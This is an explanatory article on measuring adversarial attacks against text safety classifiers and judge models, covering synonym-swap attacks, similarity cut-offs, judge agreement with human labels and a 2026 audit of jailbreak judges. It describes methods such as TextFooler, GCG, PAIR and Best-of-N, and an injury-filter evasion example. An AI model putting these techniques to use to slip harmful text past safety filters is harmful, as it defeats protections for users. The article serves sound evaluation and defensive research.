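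Film reviews probably make the attacks look better than they would on harmful text. A review often gives several clues to its verdict, so one bad synonym may not change the label. A description of an injury can depend on a single word, such as "wrist" in the sentence about Marta. Counting the changed words helps little, because Dyrmishi and colleagues found no relationship between how many words an attack changed and whether people still gave the text its correct label.

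### Why the scores go wrong

Some of the damage to meaning happens when an attack chooses replacement words, before any similarity score is used. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 word swaps by PWWS, an attack that takes its synonyms from WordNet. Only 20.2% of the new words were synonyms of the original word in the sense it had in the sentence, while 75.4% were synonyms of a different sense. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" is a fair replacement, but WordNet also offers "urge", which fits another sense of "recommend".

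Word vectors did worse as a source of synonyms. Among the 30 words nearest to a given word, Chiang and Lee found on average 0.2 synonyms in the right sense and one in the wrong sense. About 27 of the 30 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the word. Chiang and Lee used WordNet as the standard and did not have people judge those 27, some of which may have been acceptable. Still, the attack depends heavily on the cut-offs to remove bad candidates.

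The word cut-off removes only some kinds of bad candidate. Chiang and Lee measured how well word similarity separates synonyms in the right sense from other words, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.98 against antonyms, as expected, since researchers had adjusted the vectors to push antonyms apart. It scored only 0.63 against synonyms in the wrong sense. Against other forms of the same word, such as a plural or a different tense, it scored 0.43, which means that "films" tends to look closer to "film" than a true synonym does. A stricter cut-off therefore leaves mostly trivial changes. The example Morris and colleagues chose to illustrate their stricter attack changes only "film" to "films".

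A more basic problem is that sentence encoders respond mainly to how many words two sentences share. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in news items and measured how far the similarity fell. Antonyms lowered it by about as much as synonyms did. Even when the replacements were random common words, it stayed above roughly 0.80, while many attacks set their cut-off at around 0.85 or lower. They found the same behaviour in several encoders, which did not surprise them because most encoders are not trained to tell apart sentences that differ by only a few words.

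Herel and colleagues attribute the trouble with antonyms to how the encoders are trained. Much of the training consists of predicting words or sentences from the surrounding text, and "good" and "bad" appear in the same contexts. The encoder that TextFooler uses gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90. When "good" is replaced with "tasty" instead, which is odd but still praise, the similarity is 0.89, so no cut-off can accept the second pair and reject the first.

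They built a replacement encoder from seven classifiers trained on labelled data. It gave the opposite pair a similarity score of 0.63 and the "tasty" pair 0.95. When TextFooler used this encoder on hate speech, the share of successful attacks that people judged similar in meaning to the original rose from 39% to 70%. On offensive tweets it rose from 27% to 45%, so more than half still failed this human check.

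These encoders are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones are better at many things but still have trouble with negation. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) describes "negation blindness" in general-purpose encoders and argues that the usual definition of similarity mainly reflects topic. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with an encoder called SONAR, using a long sentence which says that additional funding "may be available" for some grants. Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave a higher similarity of 0.98.

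Besides negation, *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists other small changes that matter, including changes in which word a description applies to and in who does what to whom. These are common in the text a safety classifier handles. "The knife missed the door and hit Tom" describes an injury and "The knife missed Tom and hit the door" does not, though the sentences contain the same words. Researchers can train an encoder to distinguish such sentences, but it then generalizes less well when used for search, as the paper's title indicates.

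*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) examines systems of AI agents that use a similarity cut-off to check decisions. It first compares reversals of a decision with faithful restatements of it. In all 180 cases, the restatement moved the vector further than the reversal did, 2.6 to 10.3 times as far. But a reversal usually adds or swaps a word or two, while a restatement replaces many. When the test controlled for the number of shared words, the reversal moved the vector more in 29 of 36 comparisons. So the encoders do register negation, and the paper suggests that their reputation for missing it comes from unfair comparisons.

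An attack on a safety classifier makes this unfair comparison, because nothing keeps the number of shared words equal. The sentence about Marta's watch differs from the original by one word, while the X-ray sentence keeps hardly any of the wording. A score that depends heavily on shared words will tend to rank the watch sentence higher, and a strict cut-off will keep it and discard the X-ray sentence. Raising the cut-off does not help with rewrites like the X-ray sentence, which a tester of an injury filter most wants to find.

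Similarity scores can still help sort a large pile of rewrites into more and less promising ones, but they can't show whether a particular text is still harmful. Hauser and colleagues found a strong relationship between both kinds of score and the chance that people would accept a swap. But they also found acceptable swaps well below the cut-offs that Morris and colleagues had chosen, so anyone using those cut-offs would lose them. A program can also search for texts that get a misleading score from the encoder, just as it searches for texts that the classifier mislabels.

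### Why errors gather among the apparent successes

Even rare errors can distort the results. If nine out of ten rewrites keep their harm, the share of apparent successes that are genuine can still be far lower than nine out of ten, because the classifier is more likely to pass harmless texts than harmful ones.

The share of candidates that people find to be still harmful is the confirmation rate. It depends on three quantities:

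- *q* is the share of rewrites that keep the harm.
- *m* is the classifier's miss rate, the share of harmful rewrites that it passes.
- *s* is the share of harmless rewrites that it passes, which is one minus its false alarm rate.

Out of all the rewrites, a share *qm* are harmful and pass, and a share *(1 − q)s* are harmless and pass. Together these are the candidates, so

*confirmation rate = qm / (qm + (1 − q)s)*

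With *q* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.9, 900 of 1,000 rewrites are still harmful, and the classifier correctly passes 90 of the 100 harmless ones. These numbers are hypothetical. Only the miss rate changes from row to row.

| Miss rate *m* | Harmful texts passed | Harmless texts passed | Apparent successes | Confirmation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 90 | 540 | 83% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 180 | 50% |
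| 2% | 18 | 90 | 108 | 17% |
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 99 | 9% |

If a classifier misses half of all harmful texts, five in six apparent successes against it are real, compared with only one in six if it misses 2%. The rewriting program is the same in both cases and keeps the harm just as often. But the better classifier catches nearly all the rewrites that are still harmful, so most of those that get past it are no longer harmful.

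Without human labels, a researcher would see only the column of apparent successes. By that measure, the classifier with a 2% miss rate fails on 10.8% of the rewrites, about five times its real miss rate, and even a perfect classifier would appear to fail on 9%. If the developers halved the miss rate to 1%, the apparent figure would fall only to 9.9%, and they could easily conclude that their work had achieved almost nothing.

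Better rewriting helps, but against the classifier that misses 2%, the program would have to keep the harm in 99.6% of its rewrites to bring the confirmation rate back up to 83%.

The formula also treats *q* as fixed, which favours the attack. Real programs try many versions of a text and keep those that lower the classifier's score. When the classifier is good, removing the harm is one of the surest ways to lower its score, so the search tends to select rewrites like the broken watch. Most of GPT-3's paraphrases that got past the classifier in the injury project were harmless, which fits this pattern.

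A similarity cut-off improves the confirmation rate only if it removes a larger share of the harmless rewrites than of the harmful ones. Suppose it keeps 90% of the harmful rewrites and 50% of the harmless ones, and that its mistakes are independent of the classifier's. Against the classifier that misses 2%, about 16 harmful and 45 harmless texts would remain, and the confirmation rate would rise from 17% to 26%.

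## If a second model could judge, why not use it as the classifier?

A researcher can ask a judge model whether a rewrite is harmful instead of comparing it with the original text. The judge reads the rewrite and the written definition of harm, then answers yes or no as a human labeller would. It could judge hundreds of thousands of rewrites without anyone having to read them.

Ziegler and colleagues relied on people, not a second model, to judge whether a text was still injurious. If you had another model that could tell, Ziegler told Filan, "you should have just used that as your classifier". That reason has little to do with how good the models of 2021 were. If it is right, better models don't remove the need for people, because any model good enough to be the judge ought to become the classifier.

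### The argument in four steps

An appendix to the injury paper makes a similar argument about language models that write attacks. Applied to judges, it goes like this:

1. To replace people, a judge has to recognize harmful texts that the classifier passed.
2. A model that reliably recognizes those texts knows something about harm that the classifier doesn't. Used alone or alongside the classifier, it would make a better filter.
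3. The developers can therefore deploy it as the new classifier.
4. The new classifier has misses of its own, and the judge can't find them, because they are the texts it gets wrong.

On this view, a team's best classifier is always the one that none of its models can check.

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, make a related point about red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures. Many red-teaming programs search for prompts that make a language model write toxic text, and they use an existing classifier to recognize that text. Anyone with such a classifier could use it to filter the model's training data or outputs, so the search adds little. Casper and colleagues found that earlier studies rarely compared their methods with this kind of filtering.

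A judge might do well on the texts that the classifier passes and badly on everything else, which would make it a poor replacement for the classifier. The developers could still run it as a second stage on whatever the classifier lets through.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle. Suppose a judge wrongly calls one harmless text in ten harmful. In a test with a hundred candidates, that produces at most ten wrong confirmations, which a person can weed out in a few minutes. In deployment, where nearly all text is harmless, the same judge would block about a tenth of the harmless messages that the classifier had passed. So a model can be unacceptable as a filter and still be useful for checking attacks, although it only shortens the list that a person has to check.

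### What Ziegler took back

The argument was originally about attackers. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that they couldn't rely on a language model to know better than their best classifier, because if it did, there would be some way to use that knowledge to build a better classifier.

Filan told Ziegler that this reasoning didn't quite make sense to him. A program that searches for weak spots also produces texts for people to label, and those labels give the classifier new information to learn from, even if the program can't identify which texts are harmful. Ziegler agreed that the claim was "maybe" a "little bit overstated", and that an automated attacker could be a good way to find the texts most worth showing to people.

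Ziegler still defended the narrower claim that the attacker shouldn't be able to produce failures reliably if it and the classifier start from the same base model, or know roughly the same things, and nobody adds much new data. Filan suggested that a model might contain useful knowledge that its answers don't reflect. Ziegler replied that ordinary training adjusts a model's weights in whatever direction improves its answers, so it might well have used that knowledge already. He allowed that a method that inspected the model's internal computation might do better.

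The team had tried using disagreement between models in two ways. In one, people labelled the texts that a group of classifiers disagreed about. The team had trained these classifiers from the same base model, with different settings and on different subsets of the data. Ziegler told Filan that the method made better use of each label, though the improvement was too small to include in the paper.

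The other attempt did not involve people. Ziegler and colleagues trained two classifiers on somewhat different data, then rewarded a language model for writing texts on which the two strongly disagreed. If one classifier calls a text injurious and the other calls it safe, one of them must be wrong, so every such text would expose a mistake. But the language model often produced harmless texts that one classifier had wrongly flagged, when the goal was to find injurious texts that one had missed. It also kept writing much the same thing, a common problem with this kind of training called mode collapse.

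The researchers dropped the idea without investigating why it produced so many false alarms, but their other results suggest an explanation. They had built their classifiers to avoid misses above almost everything else, so nearly all the mistakes on ordinary text were false alarms. A program that gets the same reward for either kind of mistake will tend to find the more common kind. The two classifiers in this experiment may have made a smaller share of false alarms, but they would have had to be very different from the others for misses to be easier to find.

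Disagreement could therefore point people to texts worth labelling, but it couldn't show which classifier was right.

### When a judge can know more than the classifier

The third step assumes that developers can deploy the judge, which is sometimes impossible.

One obstacle is cost. Ziegler and colleagues assume that developers can detect any catastrophic output during training but can't afford to check everything afterwards. For example, people might closely examine a few tens of thousands of outputs, but not hundreds of millions. A large, slow judge model could also be too expensive to run on every output. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) includes this expense among its objections to relying on judges for safety.

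Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared the costs of language models and two cheap classifiers by having them grade the same essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much and took 5 to 350 times as long. A team might pay that to check a few hundred candidates but not to check every message. The extra money also bought surprisingly little accuracy, since each cheap classifier was significantly less accurate than the language models in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

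A judge can also have information that the classifier will never get. When a program rewrites a harmful text, the researcher can show the judge both versions and tell it that the original was harmful. A real attacker sends only the rewrite, so a judge that depends on seeing the original can't replace the classifier, however accurate it is.

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested how much the information a judge is given matters by varying only that information. In one test, three judges had to spot claims that a source document didn't support. They were scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Across the whole study, the information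 given to the judges mattered more than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

In one of their examples, a user asks an AI assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant replies that the passages it found don't give the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. Once it could see the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price per square foot.

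A judge that can see the sentence about Marta's wrist should likewise notice easily that the rewrite is about her watch. But the original could also mislead it. A judge that has just read about a broken wrist may see an injury in a vague rewrite where a fresh reader would see none. Kumar and colleagues didn't study attacks on classifiers, but they found that extra material can lower a judge's precision, the share of its complaints that identify a real error. When judges checked news summaries against the original article, adding a correct reference summary erased 82% of the precision they had gained from seeing the article. Some attacks also have no original to show the judge, including those that the injury project's contractors wrote from scratch.

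Even when the original helps, people have supplied part of the answer, because someone had to label it as harmful. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found something similar for models used as judges to grade answers to questions. The judges struggled when they couldn't answer the question themselves, and giving them a correct answer written by a person helped. A weak judge with good reference answers agreed with people more than a stronger judge with answers written by a model.

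### A second opinion from GPT-3

A judge may also succeed simply because it wasn't the model under attack. The attacker tuned the text to one classifier's score, and another model may classify it quite differently.

A 2022 forum discussion offers a small test of this. Ziegler had posted *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022) under his initials. The post included a close variant of the exploding-heart passage, which his co-author Nate Thomas had got past the filter in about 40 minutes. In this version, the man's eyes explode after the quiet talk about a garden, and the filter's estimated chance of an injury was 0.1%.

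Quintin Pope, a reader, tried the passage on GPT-3. When Pope simply asked whether it contained violence or injury, GPT-3 also got it wrong. When the prompt had GPT-3 "move through the text step by step", it found nothing violent in the sentences about the garden and then flagged the explosion. But the more usual "think step by step" often led to confused or irrelevant reasoning, and in Pope's example GPT-3 concluded that the text contained no violence.

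Thomas replied that a different model could be expected to get the passage right, because the attack hadn't targeted that model. The relevant question was how easily someone could find a failure by attacking GPT-3 with the same rewriting tools. Pope answered that GPT-3 had also failed when asked directly, so the success came from the step-by-step reasoning rather than the change of model. Pope thought it would be interesting to attack GPT-3 while it reasoned this way, but said the tools might be hard to adapt because they trace how each word affects a single score, and a model that writes out its reasoning doesn't produce such a score.

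Thomas's question matters most for a filter, which has to withstand attacks aimed at it. A judge that sees only finished candidates has an easier job, because the attacker tuned them against a different model. Pope's result is mildly encouraging for that use, although it concerns only one passage and Pope had adjusted the prompt while knowing the right answer. It is also a warning, because GPT-3 made the same mistake as the filter without the reasoning, even though nobody had attacked it.

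### Shared blind spots

If the classifier and the judge tend to get the same kind of text wrong, the judge will fail on the texts that the researcher needs it to check.

In the previous section's example, a classifier with a 2% miss rate passed 18 of 900 harmful rewrites, along with 90 harmless ones. Three hypothetical judges now check these 108 candidates.

| Judge | Harmful texts confirmed (of 18) | Harmless texts confirmed (of 90) | Total confirmed | Share of these that are harmful |
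|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time on each kind | 16 | 9 | 25 | 64% |
| The same, but catches only half of the classifier's misses | 9 | 9 | 18 | 50% |
| Always agrees with the classifier | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Even when the judge shares no blind spot with the classifier, one in three of the texts it confirms as harmful is harmless, because harmless candidates outnumber harmful ones five to one. When they partly share a blind spot, half of the confirmed texts are harmless.

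The second judge's errors are also the hardest to notice. It confirms 18 texts, which happens to be the true number of misses, so the researcher would report the correct miss rate of 2%. But nine of those texts are harmless, and the judge has rejected nine harmful ones. If the researcher trains the next classifier on the judge's verdicts, it will learn to block the nine harmless texts and pass the nine harmful ones. The researcher most needs to find those harmful texts, because both models got them wrong.

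An ordinary accuracy test could easily hide a second judge's weakness on harmful text that the classifier misses. Suppose the judge recognizes 801 of the 882 harmful rewrites that the classifier blocked and nine of the 18 that it passed. That is 810 of 900, or 90%, so a researcher who tested the judge on typical harmful text would not learn that it recognizes only 50% of the classifier's misses.

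Measuring accuracy on the candidates themselves isn't enough either. The second judge classifies 90 of the 108 correctly, or 83%. The judge that always agrees with the classifier rejects every candidate, so it also gets 90 right, but it finds nothing. A researcher needs separate figures for the harmful and the harmless candidates, which requires knowing which are which.

There is good evidence that language models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, answered by 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another set, answered by 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same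 company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A researcher who replaces a weak judge with a strong one may therefore gain less independence than they expect.

Kim and colleagues also tried using some of the models as judges of the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. It understated the accuracy of better models, because it couldn't give them credit for correctly answering questions it had got wrong.

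These percentages don't carry over directly to safety classifiers, because two models that both get a yes-or-no question wrong must have given the same answer. We need to know how often the judge fails when the classifier has failed, and Rao and Callison-Burch come closer to measuring that. They looked at the most confident errors of each of two classifiers. The language models repeated one classifier's wrong verdicts 96.0% of the time, compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors were independent. For the other classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. An attack on a safety classifier also looks for confident errors, since it pushes the score of a harmful text as close to zero as it can.

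They also combined each classifier with a language model, which took over whenever the classifier was unsure. This helps only if the language model is right where the classifier is wrong. Even when they used the correct answers to choose the best threshold for handing over, the combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. This tests the argument's second step, because a judge that was good at spotting the classifier's errors would have made the combination much more accurate.

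Rao and Callison-Burch studied the grading of essays, conversations and answers, so the overlap in errors may be larger or smaller for harmful text. Some of the shared errors may also come from the human labels. On most scales, the models gave lower ratings than people, and people may have been following unwritten conventions. The same could happen with a harm policy if the labellers have agreed on how to treat borderline cases but nobody has told the models.

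### When the attack can fool the judge

So far, the judge has only read texts that the search had already produced. Many attacks instead use a second model during the search and keep only the versions it accepts. The search can then succeed by fooling either model.

Morris calls the resulting errors second-order adversarial examples, which fool the model that checks whether the meaning has changed. A first-order adversarial example fools the classifier while keeping its meaning.

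His main example comes from a task in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. Given "Two bearded men sit side by side", the classifier correctly said that "Two men are sitting down" follows. The attack changed the second sentence to "Two women are standing down", and the classifier correctly called it a contradiction. But the similarity model gave the two versions a score of 0.93, so a typical attack would have accepted the change and counted the classifier's correct answer as a failure.

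To find out how common such cases were, Morris ran two kinds of attack. The first was an ordinary attack on a classifier, which replaced words with synonyms from WordNet and kept the similarity score above a cut-off. The second attacked the similarity model by replacing at least three words with their opposites, which should change the meaning. It succeeded if the score stayed above the cut-off. In both attacks, a language model rejected replacements that were too unlikely in the sentence. Morris repeated the experiment at many cut-offs, with two similarity models and nine classifiers. At any given cut-off, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the one using opposites.

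Morris took this as a sign that most adversarial examples reported for text may be genuine, but the comparison is too indirect to show that. He assumed that a synonym swap with a high similarity score had kept the meaning, but Chiang and Lee found that WordNet often supplies a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. Attacks also change the meaning in many ways besides swapping in three opposites. The result shows only that one search succeeded more often than another. Audits in which people read the altered texts are better evidence of how many are genuine.

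On two fixed sets of closely worded sentence pairs, a similarity model called BERTScore was better than its rival at telling pairs with the same meaning from pairs with different meanings. But when Morris tested both models in the attacks, the rival did better in all nine comparisons. A researcher who chose a judge by its results on the fixed sets would therefore have chosen the model that was easier to fool. Morris suspected that BERTScore was better at detecting changes of one or two words and worse at detecting larger ones.

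Casper and colleagues saw much the same problem with a model that judged single texts. They trained a program to write prompts that would make a version of GPT-3 state falsehoods, and used a classifier to decide which statements were false. In one run, they trained the classifier on an existing set of true and false claims. It labelled 61% of GPT-3's ordinary statements false, and 95% of the statements produced by the program's prompts. But the new statements showed no apparent tendency to be false. They were mostly toxic or violent descriptions that made no claim, and the program had learned to elicit them because the classifier labelled them false.

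The researchers then built a classifier from 20,000 GPT-3 statements, which people had labelled as obviously true, obviously false or neither. With these labels, the program produced garbled political claims of the kind that people associate with misinformation. When ChatGPT supplied the labels instead, the program again satisfied the classifier without producing falsehoods.

The success with human labels is less certain than the two failures. The researchers judged it by looking at examples, many of which were barely coherent. The human labels were also noisy, since two people gave the same label only 60.5% of the time. But the failures do show that a judge can give a 95% success rate to an attack that has achieved nothing.

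A researcher who has to use a judge model should run it only after the attack's search has finished. The judge may still share the classifier's errors, but the search will not have been optimized to exploit errors that only the judge makes.

### What remains of the argument

A second model can find some of a classifier's misses without being a suitable replacement for it. It may be too expensive to run on every message, or it may need the original text, which no attacker would provide. It may also raise too many false alarms for everyday use but still pick out messages worth reading.

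In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) studied evaluations in which a judge model labels many outputs and people label a smaller number to correct for the judge's bias. They showed mathematically that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

Ziegler's argument still holds for the best judge a team has, even if that judge has extra information. The team has no better model to check its verdicts, and comparing it with weaker models shows only where they disagree. A person has to read the candidates to find out how many of the classifier's 18 misses the judge catches.

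## How well do judge models agree with people on attacked text?

To test a judge model, researchers have people label a sample of texts and count how often the judge gives the same answer. Agreement rates published in 2026 range from about 50%, no better than chance, to 96%. Judges agree with people most when the criteria are explicit, when there is a known answer to compare the text with, and when nobody has searched for texts that the judge gets wrong. Someone attacking a safety classifier can write explicit criteria, but a newly rewritten text has no known answer to compare it with, and the attack may well involve a search for texts that the judge gets wrong.

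A raw percentage can flatter a judge. If 90% of the texts in a sample are harmful, a judge that calls everything harmful agrees with people 90% of the time. Many studies therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

*κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)*

Here *p_o* is the observed share of matching answers, and *p_e* is the share expected to match if each side gave its answers at random in the same overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the judge that calls everything harmful gets 0.

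### Clear questions and known answers

Current judge models do well on narrow questions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether AI coding agents overstep their bounds, compared three judges (Gemini-3-Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2) with the majority vote of three annotators on 200 samples. The judges agreed strongly with people on specific checks, such as file reading. They had more trouble deciding whether an agent had followed its instructions, because that meant tracing everything it did through a long log.

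In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol graded four models' answers to questions about obscure facts and agreed with people on 90% to 93% of the answers. It ranked the four models in the same order as people did, but for every model it marked slightly more answers as complete, by 1.4 percentage points on average. A judge can therefore be wrong about one answer in thirteen and still get the total nearly right, because most of its errors cancel out. Those errors still matter to a researcher who needs the right label on each text.

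Even a small judge model can agree closely with people when it is given the correct answer. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that plant false documents among the sources an AI system looks up. Their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, saw the question, the correct answer, the wrong answer that the attacker wanted and the system's reply. It matched the majority of three annotators 96.4% of the time on whether the reply was correct, and 93.3% of the time on whether the attack had succeeded. The attack's success rate was 60.4% according to the judge and 59.4% according to the annotators. The judge only had to compare a reply with two written answers, and the attack had not used the judge's verdicts to choose its documents. Researchers have no such answer key when they check whether the X-ray sentence still describes an injury.

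When the criteria are explicit, a judge model can agree with people nearly as often as they agree with each other. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI models, six annotators and a judge decided whether replies broke a stated rule. The judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), while the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76).

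But a judge may not follow the criteria it is given. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges new information and changing definitions of safety. The judges could learn from new information, but they rarely changed their verdicts when the context or definition conflicted with how they already judged safety. That would be a problem for a policy like the injury project's, which counts wounding a vampire as an injury but not wounding a zombie. A judge that applied a different definition of injury might agree with people on broken wrists but not follow the policy on edge cases.

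Even the strongest models struggle with judgments that depend heavily on context. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), four judges, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, disagreed substantially about whether AI agents had handled private information properly. They agreed more with each other and with the researchers' own careful labels when their prompts included paid annotators' ratings of the same response. This method makes better use of human labels but still requires them.

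### Judging the replies of attacked chatbots

Most measurements of how well judge models agree with people on attacked text come from jailbreaks, where the judge evaluates the chatbot's reply. In an attack on a safety classifier, the judge evaluates the altered text itself. In both cases, an attack counts as successful whenever the judge labels the text it evaluates as harmful.

Some studies find very high agreement. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), three annotators labelled 100 replies as harmful or not, and GPT-4 matched the majority on 96. The annotators also rarely disagreed with each other, so the sample probably contained few borderline replies.

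Agreement falls when the harm is less obvious. *SciIntBench* (2026) tested whether models would help with research misconduct when requests were framed in five different ways. Three annotators labelled 1,000 of the replies. Agreement was lowest for covertly framed requests, both among the annotators and between annotators and judges. The two judge models agreed with each other on 96.3% of 20,548 replies, while pairs of annotators agreed on 90.5% to 93.2% of their sample. The judges' higher agreement with each other doesn't mean they were more accurate than the annotators.

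Other judges give very different results. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, used two recent safety judges, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B and GPT-OSS-safeguard-20B, to score the same attacks and replies. For two of the attacked models, the judges' success rates differed by about 30%, so the choice of judge alone would have changed the headline result.

### An audit with 6,642 human labels

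The most pessimistic figures come from an audit of March 2026, which was designed to find out how judges cope with attacks. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and sent them to four chatbots: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-3-32B. They sent the requests both as written and with four kinds of attack:

- GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the request.
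- GCG-REINFORCE does the same but uses a judge's scores to guide the search.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly.
- Best-of-N makes many randomly garbled copies of the request and picks the reply that a judge rates most harmful.

The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and paid labellers, who first had to pass a ten-question quiz, to label another 4,272. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the paid assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts. Each reply got a score from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or higher counted as harmful.

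They then tested four judges from the research literature: AegisGuard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and a classifier released with HarmBench. On 2,746 replies, chosen so that half were harmful, guessing would have been right half the time. Three of the judges scored 51%, 54% and 59%. Accuracy also depended on which chatbot wrote the reply. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to the unaltered requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's.

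A badly chosen threshold can make a good judge look poor, so the researchers also computed the AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful reply higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. For JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B's replies, it ranged from 0.48 under GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 under GCG, so no threshold would have made JailJudge reliable on these replies.

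Combining the judges didn't solve the problem. For each reply, the researchers measured agreement as

*1 − H(p)*

where *p* is the share of judges that called the reply harmful and *H* is the entropy, a measure of how evenly they split. The result is 1 if they all agree and 0 if they split two against two. Across the 100 requests, more agreement did not reliably mean more accuracy, and on several requests the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. The judge that scored 59% overall was right on only 30% of the replies that the other three had all misjudged, so the judges shared many of their errors.

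### How a search collects false alarms

Standard tests count a jailbreak as successful if the judge flags any of the replies it produced. With enough replies, even a careful judge will flag a harmless one. If it wrongly flags a share *a* of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *N* harmless replies is

*1 − (1 − a)^N*

For a judge that wrongly flags only one harmless reply in a thousand, this gives:

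| Harmless replies judged | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

In the audit, Best-of-N made up to 10,000 attempts per request. An attack like this keeps whatever the judge flags, including false alarms, so it can appear to succeed on almost every request without getting a single harmful reply, even if nobody intends this.

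Optimising against a judge can be worse, because the search uses each score to select what to try next and so moves towards texts that the judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. The experiment by Casper and colleagues clearly shows this. The audit's evidence is weaker. Human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat as the attacks progressed, which fits the idea that the searches weren't making the replies more harmful. But the judges' scores didn't rise consistently either, and they should rise if a search is exploiting a judge. The human ratings may also have had little room to rise, because people rated only replies that a judge had already flagged.

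The researchers corrected each reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its flagged replies that people also called harmful. If the reported rate is 90% and people confirm 30% of the flagged replies, the corrected rate is 27%. Several attacks had much lower success rates after the correction. In one comparison, best-of-N went from the highest success rate to the lowest.

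This correction suits an attack that stops at its first flagged reply. An attack that has produced several flagged replies to the same request is more likely to have at least one real success. If each reply independently has a 22% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 71% for five replies and 92% for ten. The audit therefore recommends collecting several flagged replies per request. This helps less if the judge misclassifies all the chatbot's replies to a particular request, and the audit's results suggest that this happens. Multiplying by precision also doesn't account for harmful replies the judge missed.

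### How far the coin-flip result reaches

Another judge, called StrongREJECT, first scored every reply, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5, so the labelled replies were not typical. Most jailbreak attempts end in a refusal, and labelling thousands of refusals would have used up the budget.

This selection can make a good judge look useless. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful. A judge catches 90 of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 99 (1%) of the others, so it is right about 98.9% of the time. But only 90 of the 189 replies it flagged are harmful, so a second judge that gave the same answers would be right on 48% of them. If the researchers then balanced the set to have equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the second judge would score 50%.

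One result suggests that selection explains a good part of the audit's low figures. The HarmBench classifier did badly even on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to unaltered requests, which involved no attack. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found the same classifier 83% accurate on 100 labelled replies from a public test set.

The audit's figures are still the right ones for some purposes, because a paper would report flagged replies as successes. The audit shows that many were not, and that running four more judges of the same sort would not have separated the real successes from the false ones. It doesn't show that judges are wrong half the time on everything an attack produces.

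The labels also measured whether the chatbot complied, regardless of whether its answer was usable. Malicious code that would never run counted as harmful if the chatbot wrote it without refusing. A judge that looks for usable instructions would be marked wrong for calling such code harmless, although its verdict would be correct under many safety policies. Under a stricter standard that required usable answers, the attacks' true success rates would be even lower.

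The judges were also small, specialised models. The HarmBench classifier, for example, was built on Llama 2, a 2023 model. The audit left out proprietary models because companies change or withdraw them without notice, and because sending them harmful text to judge often got accounts suspended. It therefore didn't measure how well GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro would judge the same replies.

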